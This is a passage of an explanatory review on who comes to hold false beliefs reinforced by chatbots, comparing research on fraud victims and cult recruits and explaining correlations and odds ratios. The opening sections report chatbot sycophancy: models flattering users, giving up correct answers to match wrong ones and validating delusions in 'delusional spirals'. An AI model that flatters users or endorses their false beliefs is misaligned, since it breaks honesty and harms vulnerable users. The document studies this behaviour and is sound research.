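# Who Is Susceptible to AI-Reinforced False Beliefs and Why Disadvantage Predicts It Poorly

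## What susceptibility means and how it is measured

An AI-reinforced false belief is a false belief that a person adopts or comes to hold more firmly while talking with a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Most are probably minor, such as faith in a weak business plan that the chatbot praised. But a few people have become certain that they had made a great mathematical discovery or that the chatbot was conscious. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites almost 300 such cases collected by the Human Line Project, a support organisation, and at least 14 deaths linked to the serious ones.

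A common assumption is that the poor, the less educated, the old and the mentally ill are at risk. Research papers usually use the word "vulnerable". Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, start from reports of chatbots "fueling delusions in vulnerable users". Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, mention vulnerable populations, existing mental health conditions and poor access to healthcare together, and conclude that these groups face a greater risk of harm. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin made a narrower claim, which covers illness but not income or schooling. In a 2026 paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, quoted in Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking*, he wrote that chatbots might amplify delusions "particularly in users already vulnerable to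 psychosis".

The assumption matters because it determines whom safeguards should protect. The Lancet Psychiatry paper called for protocols to safeguard vulnerable groups, the journalist Rachel Sim reported. A developer can use targeted safeguards, which apply only to users in a risk group, if the people at risk form a recognisable minority. Otherwise, targeting misses most of the people who come to harm and restricts many who never would. The alternatives are conversation-triggered safeguards, which switch on when a conversation becomes dangerous, whoever the user is, and universal safeguards, such as training the chatbot to flatter all users less.

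### Sycophancy and the delusional spiral

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to prioritize agreeing with or flattering the user over accuracy. Researchers still disagree on its exact meaning, and *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) separates two kinds of research. Studies of substantive sycophancy vary a signal from the user, such as a stated opinion or a wrong answer, and check whether the model's judgment changes in response. Studies of social sycophancy look at praise, validation and silent acceptance of the user's framing, which can occur without changing the model's underlying judgment.

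Both kinds have been easy to find. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 test on mathematical and medical questions in which models gave up a correct answer to match a user's wrong one at a rate of 14.66%. For the social kind, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared 11 models with human judges. The models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the user's account mentioned manipulation or deception. Training is part of the cause, because developers tune models on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe.

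A delusional spiral is one or more conversations in which a user and a chatbot reinforce a false belief until the user is very confident of it. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, the user starts out unsure which of two claims is true, and a catastrophic spiral occurs if the user becomes at least 99% confident of the false one within 100 rounds of conversation. They intend this threshold to represent the point at which someone might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination. Each agreeable reply raises the user's confidence, and the user's next message then invites more agreement.

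### False belief, conspiracy belief and delusion

Psychiatrists use "delusion" more narrowly than newspapers do. Au Yeung and colleagues compare the definitions in the two main diagnostic manuals. The American manual, DSM-5-TR, describes delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change despite conflicting evidence. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 adds that the person's culture does not treat the belief as normal. The DSM's longer glossary definition, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reproduces, has a similar clause and gives religious faith as an example of a belief to exclude. Hopkins Guides' *Delusions* shortens the definition to "fixed, false, and idiosyncratic". The word "idiosyncratic" matters because fixed false beliefs are common among healthy people.

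One can place beliefs on a single scale by how firmly a person holds them and how much of the person's life they take over. Ordinary false beliefs, such as a wrong idea about a drug's side effects, are low on the scale, and people usually drop them when shown a good source. Conspiracy beliefs range across the middle, and delusions are at the top. A belief's content is a poor guide to its place on the scale. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, a review of the clinical literature, reports that the same story about 5G masts can be an ordinary conviction in one person and have delusional intensity in another.

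The scale leaves out whether anyone else shares the belief. Communities form around conspiracy theories but typically not around persecutory delusions. *Assumed shared belief about conspiracy theories in social networks protects paranoid individuals* reports less distress among paranoid people who assumed that their friends believed the same theories. Philosophers also do not agree that pathology begins at the top of the scale. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* argues that, in general, neither kind of belief comes from a disorder in how people form beliefs.

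*Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) applies a scale of this sort to chatbots. It runs from "epistemic drift", a slow shift in what feels plausible, to AI-associated delusion, and Morrin and colleagues think the mild end is much more common. An AI-associated delusion is one that arose or worsened during chatbot use, whether or not either caused the other. The term "AI psychosis" suggests more symptoms than most cases show, since hallucinations and disordered speech are rare in them. The single spectrum is still a proposal. Nobody has yet followed a large group of users over time to see whether they move from drift to delusion, and a trait that makes people drift may have little to do with who becomes deluded.

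### Three kinds of vulnerability

"Vulnerable" covers at least three conditions. Disadvantage means low income, little schooling or low social status. Clinical vulnerability means a psychiatric disorder, or symptoms or a family history that raise the risk of one. Situational vulnerability is a temporary state that can affect anyone, such as grief, sleep loss, isolation or a crisis. A wealthy lawyer who has slept four hours a night since a divorce is situationally vulnerable but not disadvantaged. A cleaner who left school at fifteen may be disadvantaged without being clinically or situationally vulnerable. Old age does not fit neatly into any of these categories and needs separate evidence.

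Morrin and colleagues list factors that recur in the histories of people with AI-associated delusions: proneness to psychosis, unstable mood, social isolation, insomnia, compulsive online behaviour and, in some early cases, use of stimulants or drugs that act on dopamine. These factors are clinical and situational, and the list doesn't include poverty or lack of schooling. However, they also point out that no one has yet measured risk factors across a population.

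The three overlap. Illness can cost a person a job, and a low income can mean less sleep and fewer people to talk to, so if a study records only income, an apparent effect of income may be due to something else. Causation can also run the other way. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* describes loneliness and stress as conditions that may prolong chatbot use, but considers it equally plausible that an existing psychiatric vulnerability comes first and drives the heavy use.

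### From exposure to consequence

Harm from a false belief develops in four steps. Exposure is encountering the influence, such as a scam offer or a long conversation with a sycophantic chatbot. Engagement is continuing to interact with it. Belief change is accepting the false claim or holding it more firmly. Consequence is the resulting harm, such as lost money, a broken relationship or a hospital stay. Susceptibility is the likelihood that a person, once exposed, adopts or strengthens the false belief. It therefore depends on engagement and belief change, while a count of victims also reflects exposure and consequence.

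Fraud researchers have measured some of these steps separately. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam. Of these, 47% refused to engage, 30% engaged without losing money and 23% engaged and paid. Belief did not always lead to a loss. Among those who engaged, 20% said that a bank, shop or other organisation had tried to intervene, often when the person was about to send the money, and about half of that group lost nothing.

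An invented example shows why exposure matters. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people with low incomes and 100 of 1,000 people with high incomes have long personal conversations with a chatbot, and that 5% of these users in each group develop a serious false belief. That makes 20 victims with low incomes and 5 with high incomes. Poorer people are half the population and 80% of the victims, even though both groups are equally susceptible. If only 3% of the poorer users had developed such a belief, and so were less susceptible than the richer users, they would still have outnumbered the richer victims by 12 to 5.

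Real exposure can also be higher among better-off people. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Individual Factors to Construct Recognition Models of Consumer Fraud Victimization*, analysed a 2015 survey of 36,202 Chinese households. About 59% had encountered a fraud attempt in the past year, and 6% of those had lost money. Households with more assets and income encountered more fraud, presumably because they had more to steal and did more business. Among households that encountered fraud, wealth and income made no significant difference to whether they lost money. Younger people encountered more fraud, but among those who encountered it, the victims were somewhat older.

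In North America, by contrast, DeLiema and colleagues found that people with household incomes of $50,000 or less were more likely to engage with scams and lose money, while education made little or no difference. Income and education, both measures of disadvantage, can therefore give different results. The sample consisted of people who had chosen to report a scam, and some may have been short of money because of the scam.

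Many surveys measure only how many people report fraud. In the European data of *Consumer Fraud against Older Adults in Digital Society*, 57.2% of people aged 18 to 34 reported fraud, against 46.7% of those aged 65 and over. Younger people could be more gullible or could spend more time shopping online, and we can't tell which from these percentages alone.

### Reading the numbers

Most studies of susceptibility report a correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two traits have no linear relationship. A correlation of 0.2 means little to most readers, so it helps to turn it into a chance. For two normally distributed traits with correlation r, the chance that a person in the upper half on one is also in the upper half on the other is

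1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula can be derived geometrically. If both traits are put on a standard scale, the second can be written as Y = rX + √(1 − r²)·Z, where Z is noise unrelated to X. Plotted with X and Z as the axes, the population is equally dense in every direction from the centre, so the share of people inside any wedge from the centre is the wedge's angle divided by 2π. People above average on both X and Y fill a wedge of angle π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing that angle by 2π gives their share of the population, and dividing that share by ½, the share above average on X, gives the formula.

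| Correlation (r) | Chance of being in the upper half on the second trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (a coin toss) |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 67% |

*CL*, a teaching note by Wuensch (2015), gives the same figures. *Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019) illustrates the idea with the heights of fathers and sons, which correlated at 0.4 in a classic data set. A father of above-average height had a 63% chance of having a son of above-average height. Guessing a person's susceptibility from a trait that correlates with it at 0.1 will be barely more accurate than flipping a coin.

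The yardstick describes the middle of a population and understates the association at the extremes. With r = 0.3, a person in the top 5% on one trait has about a 14% chance of being in the top 5% on the other, nearly three times the 5% expected by chance. A weak correlation can therefore matter for rare and severe outcomes, although 86% of people in the top 5% on the first trait are not in the top 5% on the second. The outcome's base rate (how common it is) also limits how well any screening test can work.

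Studies with a yes-or-no outcome often report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. An odds ratio of 2 raises a 10% risk to about 18%, but a 0.1% risk to only about 0.2%, so the ratio is hard to interpret without the starting risk. Percentage points avoid this problem by giving the difference in risk directly. A rise from 10% to 15% is 5 percentage points, or a relative increase of 50%.

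In an experiment, a moderator is a characteristic of people that changes how strongly a treatment affects them. Suppose 40% of one group and 20% of another accept a false claim, and a conversation with a chatbot raises both figures by 10 percentage points. Group membership predicts who believes the claim but does not moderate the chatbot's effect. Identifying who is susceptible requires finding moderators, but many surveys can measure only the starting levels of belief.

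### Scams and cults as evidence about chatbots

Direct evidence on chatbots and delusion is recent and thin. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users. Moore and colleagues read more than 390,000 messages from real conversations, but only 19 people were involved, all of whom believed a chatbot had harmed them or had families who believed it. Au Yeung and colleagues note that nobody has good data on the many people who use chatbots intensively without apparent harm. Researchers have studied fraud, cults and conspiracy belief for decades, with larger samples and comparison groups. In these related cases, too, a person comes to accept something false under the influence of others. Some risk factors also appear in both areas of research. In DeLiema and colleagues'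 survey, people who lost money were lonelier than the rest and less likely to have had someone to discuss the offer with, which resembles the isolation in the chatbot cases.

The analogy with scams fails at an important point. A scammer has a plan, chooses targets and pushes every one of them towards the same payment. The sycophantic chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model has no aim of convincing the user of anything. It validates whatever the user has just said, and confidence in a falsehood emerges from the exchange. This may weaken a defence that works well against fraud. Only 9% of DeLiema and colleagues' respondents who already knew of the scam lost money, against 34% of those who did not, but a spiral that follows the user's own ideas has no fixed script to recognise. (A company or a criminal can set up a chatbot to persuade, and then the comparison with scams is much closer.)

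Cults also differ from chatbots by presenting recruits with an existing doctrine and a group that already agrees on it. Conspiracy theories, too, usually reach believers as finished accounts. A chatbot's validation, as Morrin and colleagues point out, often reflects the user's own beliefs rather than any social consensus. Traits that draw people to groups, or make them defer to a leader, may therefore matter less with chatbots.

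Flattery by subordinates is in some ways a closer parallel than any of these, and exposure to it rises with status rather than with disadvantage. Chandra and colleagues mention the "yes-man effect", a common explanation of why very powerful or wealthy people can seem detached from reality.

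## Fraud victims: surveys and complaint records

Investment fraud is another influence that wealthier people probably encounter more often, since someone selling fake shares has little reason to call a person without savings. *Profiling Victims of Investment Fraud* (DeLiema, Shadel and Pak, 2020) summarises earlier American research, which found that victims were more likely than the general population to be male, white and married, and that they had higher socioeconomic status. But almost any group of investors would be wealthier than the general population, so a fairer comparison is between investors who were defrauded and investors who were not.

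### Victims and other investors

DeLiema, Shadel and Pak compared victims of investment fraud with other investors in a telephone survey in August and September 2016. Interviewers reached 214 victims through a database of known fraud victims supplied by AARP, an American organisation for older people, and 813 other investors by dialling random numbers. The victims were older and more often male, and AARP's summary lists four differences in attitudes and habits.

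| | Victims | Other investors |
|---|---|---|
| Count acquiring money among life's most important achievements | 60% | 41% |
| Think the most profitable returns often come from unregulated investments | 48% | 30% |
| Get at least one investment sales call a month | 58% | 32% |
| Make five or more investment decisions a year | 42% | 11% |

DeLiema, Shadel and Pak report that victims had also bought more investments through unsolicited calls and emails, television advertisements and "free lunch" seminars. They were less likely to invest on the recommendation of someone they knew.

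Much of this reflects exposure, since a person who takes more sales calls and makes more trades has more chances to encounter fraud, whatever their judgment. The two attitudes are closer to susceptibility, but people were interviewed after the fraud and their attitudes may have changed by then. The fraud may also have led to some of the calls, if sellers pass on the names of people who have paid before.

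Even the largest gap in the table is a poor guide to which individuals will be defrauded. If one investor in ten is defrauded at some point, as earlier research estimated, then among 1,000 investors, 42 of the 100 victims and 99 of the 900 others would make five or more decisions a year. About 70% of that group would never be defrauded, and 58 of the 100 victims would fall outside it. When AARP publicised the results, Shadel similarly warned that even a person with every risk factor will not necessarily lose money.

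### How the profile changes with the fraud

The profile of the prosperous male victim applies to investment fraud in particular. *The Psychology of Consumer Fraud* (Shadel and Pak, 2007) compared known victims of investment fraud and of lottery fraud with non-victims. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's summary, investment victims were more likely to be married men with a degree, an income of at least $35,000 and good financial knowledge, while lottery victims were more likely to be women, widowed and poorer. A study that pooled the two groups could easily have found no profile.

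The age group most at risk also varies with the type of fraud. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Predicting online fraud victimisation in Australia* (2020) cites a 2011 study in which people aged 65 and over were the most likely victims of lottery-style frauds. Dating fraud was most common among people aged 45 to 54, and fraud in online transactions among those aged 18 to 24.

American complaints show a similar division. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, compares people aged 60 and over with younger adults, adjusting for the size of each group. In its figures for 2024, older people were five times as likely to report losing money to fake technical support, nearly three times as likely to report losing it to a prize or lottery scam, and 39% more likely to report losing it to a romance scam (FTC, 2025). But they were much less likely to report losses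 to job scams, online shopping fraud or investment scams.

The last of these results is surprising, since the investment fraud victims of 2016 were older than other investors. The frauds have changed since then, and many complaints now describe fake cryptocurrency platforms that people came across through social media. The two studies also identified victims in different ways.

Debt and job frauds appeal to people who need money. In an advance-fee loan scam, the victim pays a charge for a loan that never arrives, and in many job scams the applicant pays for training or equipment. In the 2019 survey by DeLiema and colleagues of people who had reported scams, those who reported advance-fee loan, prize or investment scams showed more signs of financial insecurity than the rest. (Only 23 people had reported an investment scam.)

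Studies disagree about who is most at risk of romance fraud. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* (Hanoch, Wood and colleagues, 2026), a review of fraud research, cites one literature review in which women were at greater risk and a Dutch study in which men reported more dating fraud.

The type of scam also affects how far people go along with it. The first two columns below come from the 2019 survey, and the third is calculated from them.

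| Type of scam | Engaged | Lost money | Lost money, among those who engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online purchase | 84% | 47% | 56% |
| Employment | 81% | 25% | 31% |
| Technical support | 64% | 32% | 50% |
| Fake cheque | 64% | 22% | 34% |
| Prize or lottery | 59% | 15% | 25% |
| Debt collection | 38% | 12% | 32% |
| Phishing | 18% | 4% | 22% |
| Tax collection | 15% | 3% | 20% |

People who reported online purchase scams were about 16 times as likely to have lost money as people who reported fake tax demands. No personal characteristic in the survey made nearly as much difference. Some of the gap is probably due to who files a report. A shopper may notice the scam only when the goods fail to arrive, whereas people often report a fake tax call that they recognized immediately.

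### How often people lose money and how much they lose

Older people lose the most money to fraud, but it is doubtful that they lose money most often. In the FTC's 2024 data, about 74% of fraud reports from people aged 60 and over mentioned no loss, and older people reported losses at a lower rate than younger adults. The FTC suggests that older people may be better at avoiding losses or may be more willing to report a fraud that failed.

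When older people did lose money, they lost more. The median reported loss was $417 for people in their 20s and $1,000 for people in their 70s, according to AARP, and $1,650 for those aged 80 and over, according to the FTC. One likely reason is that older people have more savings.

Totals overstate the difference because a few losses are very large. People aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $2.4 billion in 109,580 complaints, an average of about $22,000, but their median loss was $900. Losses above $100,000 made up 5% of these complaints and 68% of the money lost. Likelihood and severity can also differ widely, as they do for investment scams. Older people were less likely than younger adults to report losing money to an investment scam, but they lost more in total to these scams than to any other type of fraud.

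The newest totals, for 2025, also cannot show which age group is easier to deceive. AARP's *New FBI Report* puts reported internet-crime losses at $7.7 billion for people aged 60 and over and $4.6 billion for people in their 30s and 40s.

### Income, education and the number of approaches

Several official sources show more fraud among better-off people. Hanoch and colleagues cite data from Britain's Office for National Statistics in which people with household incomes of £50,000 were almost twice as likely to report fraud as those with incomes below £10,000. In more than 11,000 records from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, the probability of reporting fraud rose with income. In a European Union survey of nearly 30,000 people, higher income and more education were both associated with more fraud.

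Even among investors, the evidence on wealth is mixed. In *Predicting Fraud Victimization Using Classical Machine Learning*, victims had more liquid assets and net worth than non-victims but lower annual incomes, as one would expect of retired people. The defrauded investors in *The determinants of investment fraud* were not especially wealthy, with average incomes of about $12,000 and liquid assets of about $45,000. Their average loss was $365,000, far more than their liquid assets. The study's explanation is that many had sold property to invest, but gaps in the income records could also account for the difference.

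*Risk factors for fraud victimization* (Koning, Junger and Veldkamp, 2024) analysed a representative Dutch survey of nearly 3,000 people. Better-educated people encountered more attempts at investment, prize, debt and "friend-in-need" fraud, phishing, and spoofing, in which a criminal poses as a trusted organisation, but this does not mean that they were more likely to fall for them. *Who fraudsters really target* (2026), an article in Police Professional, a trade magazine for police officers, reported that higher education predicted victimisation in six categories of fraud in a large European study. That claim appears to come from the Dutch finding about exposure, by way of Hanoch and colleagues.

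Koning, Junger and Veldkamp modelled exposure, susceptibility and victimisation separately. They found no clear profile of the people most at risk, apart from low self-control, a non-Western immigrant background and frequent internet use. Income was unrelated to susceptibility.

As in the earlier example of chatbot users, exposure and susceptibility can pull in opposite directions. For two groups A and B,

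victim rate of A ÷ victim rate of B = (exposure of A ÷ exposure of B) × (susceptibility of A ÷ susceptibility of B)

where susceptibility is the share of exposed people who pay. Suppose that fraudsters approach 60% of graduates and 30% of other people in a year, and that 5% of the graduates they approach pay, against 8% of the others. The graduates' victim rate is 3%, and the others' is 2.4%. The first ratio on the right is 2 and the second is 0.625, which multiply to 1.25. A survey of victims would make graduates look 25% more at risk, while an experiment that showed everyone the same offer would find them harder to fool.

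Knowledge of fraud is also linked to victimisation in two ways. In *Capturing Adults' Familiarity With Financial Fraud* (2026), respondents listed the kinds of fraud they could think of. Those who mentioned identity or consumer scams were more likely to have been targets, and those who mentioned scams based on threats were less likely to have lost money. Some people may know about a fraud because someone has tried it on them.

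### Who pays once approached

The best evidence that disadvantage raises susceptibility comes from DeLiema and colleagues' 2019 survey of people who had all encountered a scam. People with low incomes were more likely to pay, as were lonely people. Financial strain was a stronger sign of paying than spending habits were. Of those who paid, 38% said they probably or certainly could not raise $2,000 within a month, against 20% of those who did not pay. Since 23% of the whole sample paid, this implies that about 36% of the people who could not raise $2,000 had paid, compared with about 19% of everyone else.

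A median loss of $600 may account for part of this large difference. The sample was also unusual. The researchers emailed more than 90,000 people who had reported scams, and fewer than 2% sent usable replies. Respondents' average age was 56. Because 73% had a degree, the survey included few people with little schooling.

Financial knowledge also seemed to help. On a five-question quiz, people who refused to engage averaged 3.3 correct answers, those who engaged without paying 3.0 and those who paid 2.7. Rand, McCrae and Martin (2025), in *Retail Investors and Investment Fraud Victims*, cite a study of 5,500 Americans in which people with more financial knowledge were better at detecting fraud, though budgeting and paying bills on time were not enough. However, that study defined fraud as unauthorised access to accounts, and detecting this takes different skills from resisting a sales pitch.

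For investment fraud, the relationship can reverse. Rand and colleagues also cite a 2006 study that found victims knew more about finance than non-victims, the opposite of what its researchers expected. Hanoch and colleagues compare two analyses of the same Chinese household data that may help explain the disagreement. One found that financially literate people were better at detecting fraud. The other found that people with the lowest and highest financial literacy were defrauded more than those in the middle. This may be because knowledgeable people recognise more frauds but also invest more and receive more offers.

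Experiments avoid this problem by showing everyone the same material, and Hanoch and colleagues describe several. In two, people with more education were less willing to respond to mass-marketing offers. In another, they were more willing to respond to scams related to COVID-19, and less educated people did better in a test of spotting phishing emails. Neither income nor education affected how older Americans responded to a fake government agency. Older adults were generally less interested in fraudulent offers than younger adults. Willingness to answer an invented letter is only an early step towards losing money, but these results give little support to the idea that education generally protects people from fraud.

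### Overconfidence and other explanations

Hanoch and colleagues suggest two reasons why educated people might report more fraud. Education tends to bring a higher income, which attracts fraudsters, and may make people too confident that they can recognise a scam. Police Professional put the second reason first, writing that the explanation "appears to lie in overconfidence".

Rand and colleagues' study is relevant to this argument but does not establish it. They used a 2018 survey in which American investors took a knowledge quiz and rated their own knowledge from 1 to 7. Of the 1,989 investors they analysed, 490, whom they called overconfident, scored low but gave themselves above-average ratings. Another 1,093 scored high, and 406 had low scores and low self-ratings.

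The overconfident investors had the most faith in market regulation, were the most comfortable making investment decisions, and were willing to take large risks for large returns. But they also worried the most about fraud and were the most likely to have checked an adviser's background. The knowledgeable investors traded most often and held the largest share of their portfolios in stocks, so they too had something in common with fraud victims.

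Rand and colleagues tested whether investors shared traits that earlier studies had found in victims, but none of these comparisons involved actual victims. This approach can be misleading. It identified younger investors as similar to victims because they took more risks, whereas the victims in DeLiema, Shadel and Pak's survey were older than other investors. And because Rand and colleagues defined "overconfident" as having little knowledge, their study cannot show that knowledgeable people fall for fraud through overconfidence.

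The evidence about older adults is more direct. Hanoch and colleagues cite a study in which those who overestimated their financial knowledge were more susceptible to scams, and another in which confident older people were more likely to believe deceptive telemarketing. They also cite studies of investors and of people judging misinformation in which more educated people were more confident. Each link in the explanation has some support, but from different groups of people. To test the whole explanation, researchers would need to measure education, confidence, exposure and losses in the same people.

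DeLiema and colleagues tested a different psychological explanation in a 2025 report, based on an online survey of 3,087 American adults. Of these, 19% said they had lost money to a scam in the past year. Reported losses were more common among people who saw wealth as zero-sum, meaning that one person's gain is another's loss. The rate was 25% in the quarter of respondents who held this view most strongly and 14% in the quarter who held it least strongly. After adjustment for race, age, gender and income, the gap narrowed to 21% versus 14%. People who strongly believed that the world is unfair also reported more scams, while those who thought it could be both fair and unfair reported fewer.

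The researchers suggest that all-or-nothing thinkers explain away warning signs. They had also predicted that people who believed in a just world would be more susceptible, but they found no such link, though being cheated could itself convince someone that the world is unfair. A pilot survey also found no relationship between victimisation and self-efficacy, a person's general belief that they can cope. This is a reason not to assume that self-assured people are easy targets, although self-efficacy is not the same as overconfidence.

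Some victims may have made no obvious error of reasoning. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) concluded from interviews that investment-fraud victims made rational decisions on the information they had, though fraudsters had supplied much of it and exploited common biases. One victim, Kenneth, had just got his money back from bonds that had earned nothing in six years. His wife had died a few years earlier after asking him to look after her family, and his brother-in-law was in financial trouble, so an attractive investment would have met a real need. A commentary on Hanoch and colleagues' review, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms*, likewise urges researchers to look beyond "static profiles" and study how people, settings and technology combine to create "exploitable moments".

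### Who appears in the records

Most fraud never reaches an official record. The FTC cites an analysis of its surveys that found only 4.8% of victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, which handles consumer complaints. In the Netherlands, victims report 11.8% of frauds to the police, according to Koning's doctoral thesis, *Fraud studies into victimization and prevention*. Embarrassment may be one reason victims don't report fraud. In the 2019 survey of people who had reported scams, 43% of those who had refused to engage with the scammer considered fraud victims gullible, as did 36% of the victims.

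Koning and colleagues found that victims are more likely to report more serious frauds. An American study matched customer records from nine FTC cases with complaints and found a reporting rate of 2.0% in cases where the average loss was below $1,000 and 6.7% in cases where it was higher. At those rates, 1,000 victims of small frauds would file 20 complaints and 1,000 victims of larger ones would file 67. Victims of the larger frauds would be half of all victims but file 77% of the complaints. If richer or older people tend to lose more at a time, complaint records will overstate their share of victims.

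Surveys reach victims who never complained, but they miss those who do not know they were cheated or will not say so. Shadel and Pak found that many known victims denied having been cheated when asked. Researchers therefore sometimes start with a list of people known from other evidence to be victims, as DeLiema, Shadel and Pak did. This avoids the problem of denial but can introduce a different bias, because the list includes only people whose fraud was discovered and whose names were kept. AARP's members are mostly older, and if the people in its database were too, that could account for some of the age difference in the 2016 survey. The comparison group may also have included victims who did not say they had been cheated, which would have made the two groups look more alike.

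The choice of method can reverse the result for age. Older people report fewer frauds than younger adults in most of the surveys that Hanoch and colleagues review. But records from 23 law-enforcement cases showed higher victimisation rates in communities with older populations. In 20 years of payment records that investigators seized from mail-fraud operations, the odds that a victim would respond to another scam rose with age. Mail fraud may suit older targets. Older victims may also be less willing to admit a loss, or dementia may keep some of them out of surveys.

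### The same loss in different households

Fraud would harm poorer people more even if everyone were equally likely to be defrauded. Hanoch and colleagues cite a survey in which 17% of people with incomes below about $27,000 a year had been victims, the same share as among people with incomes above about $108,000. A $900 loss is 3.3% of a $27,000 income and 0.8% of a $108,000 income. The difference in harm is probably greater than that, because a household with savings can absorb the loss, while one without savings may have to borrow or miss a rent payment.

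Money trouble may then make the next offer harder to refuse. Among mail-fraud victims identified by law enforcement, those who could not cover a $2,000 emergency had fallen for more scams, though it is unclear how much their lack of money was a cause and how much it was a result. In one FTC case, a company took millions of dollars from people, many of them older or in financial distress, by promising to eliminate their credit-card debts. Many customers still owed the original debts, plus thousands of dollars in extra fees and interest, and faced lawsuits from their creditors.

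## Cult membership: studies of who joins

Joining a cult usually takes longer than paying a scammer, and recruits often become close to the people persuading them. In both respects, cult recruitment resembles months of conversation with a chatbot more closely than a scam does. Sociologists and psychiatrists studied recruitment intensively in the 1970s and 1980s, when many middle-class parents in the West were alarmed that their adult children had joined unfamiliar religions and were selling flowers in the street for them.

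Researchers disagreed about what to call these groups. "Cult" is derogatory in ordinary use, and people extend their dislike of the word to groups they know nothing about. In January 1979 Albert Gollin asked residents of Washington, DC, about several religious movements, including one he had made up. One in ten claimed to have heard of the invented cult, and more than a quarter disapproved of it (Barker, 1986, *Religious Movements*). Sociologists generally prefer "new religious movement". Barker's *New Religious Movements* uses the term for groups that became visible in their present form after the Second World War and offer answers to the ultimate questions that religions traditionally address. The term covers thousands of groups, from communes that demand total commitment to weekend courses in self-development.

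The dispute over "brainwashing" was more bitter. Some psychologists and psychiatrists thought that recruits were helpless victims of mind control, and some families paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up their faith. Most sociologists thought that calling a conversion brainwashing expressed distaste for it but did not explain it. *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements* (Anthony and Robbins, 2004) reports that by then most researchers on conversion thought their results contradicted the theory. If cults had techniques that worked on everyone, there would be little point in asking who is susceptible.

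### Barker's study of the Unification Church

Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, tested the theory on the Unification Church, founded by the Korean evangelist Sun Myung Moon. She published the results in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). ("Moonie" was the popular name for members, who now find it derogatory.) She became interested partly because of Matthew, a young member who had a good history degree from Cambridge and whose father was a professor. She could not see why he would give up his career prospects to hand out tracts.

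Barker needed about two years to get access on her own terms, which included a list of the British members from which to draw a random sample. *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (Barker, 2011) describes interviews that usually lasted eight hours or more and stays of days or weeks in the church's centres. She also gave questionnaires to members and to control groups. The archive record at British Religion in Numbers lists 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend them.

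The most informative part of the study followed more than 1,000 people who agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Barker explains in *In God's Name* that the church had almost complete control of this environment. Guests could rarely talk among themselves without a member present, and members were likely to accompany them even to the bathroom. In *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a review of the book, Sexton (1984) adds that members smothered guests with affection and withheld important information about the church. If the environment alone produced converts, nearly all the guests should have joined.

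According to Sexton, 10% of guests joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later. Most members who left did so without a deprogrammer. At around the same time, an American study of 104 potential converts had very similar results.

These figures rule out a technique that is irresistible and irreversible, but they are compatible with strong influence on a minority. Sexton put the church's full-time British membership at about 500, or roughly one person in 100,000. Among workshop guests, one in 25 were full-time members after two years. Much of this difference must come from self-selection, since people who agree to spend a weekend with a religious group are already unusual. But it is hard to think of a personality trait that would raise the odds of membership nearly that much.

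### Were the joiners weak?

Another popular explanation was that the people who joined were what Barker called "abnormally pathetic or weak". She examined this by comparing joiners with workshop guests who did not join, and both groups with people of similar age and background who had no connection to the church. Joiners were disproportionately white, middle-class and idealistic, and were often looking for a religious answer to the world's problems. About two-thirds of Western members were male, most were in their twenties, and they were no less educated than non-members. Barker found no clear sign that they were unusually suggestible. British members had more in common with the British control group than with European or American members.

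An unhappy childhood did not explain membership either. Barker thought a happy family could make someone more likely to join, perhaps because the parents had raised their children to be idealistic and to achieve things. The church offered measurable achievements, such as dollars raised and visitors recruited, and told members that these would help bring about the Kingdom of Heaven.

Two differences did emerge. Members tended to have had a "dip" in happiness and self-confidence at a later age than usual, which Sexton compares to a delayed adolescence. Asked what their ideals had been when they met the church, many members chose "something", without knowing what, where other people might have chosen career success or spiritual fulfilment. This answer separated members, near-members and non-members better than any other.

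*The "Moonies"* (Galanter, Rabkin and colleagues, 1979) found stronger evidence of distress in a representative sample of 237 members. They scored lower on a general well-being scale than people of the same age and sex, and reported significantly greater neurotic distress before their conversion. Barker's 1986 review nevertheless cites this study among those that found little evidence of weakness in converts. The two claims are compatible if "weakness" means being feeble-minded or easily led, but harder to reconcile if it includes being unhappy. Some clinical psychologists also disputed the reassuring results at the time.

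The survey asked members to remember how they had felt before joining, and converts have a reason to remember their old lives as worse than they were. Even accurate memories of distress would not show that members had a psychiatric disorder. A clinical overview in Psychiatric Times reports no particular psychiatric profile among people who become involved in cults. *Who Joins New Religious Movements and Why*, Lorne Dawson's 1996 review of twenty years of research, described recruits as typically young, well educated and middle-class.

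### Recruiters' choices and the class profile

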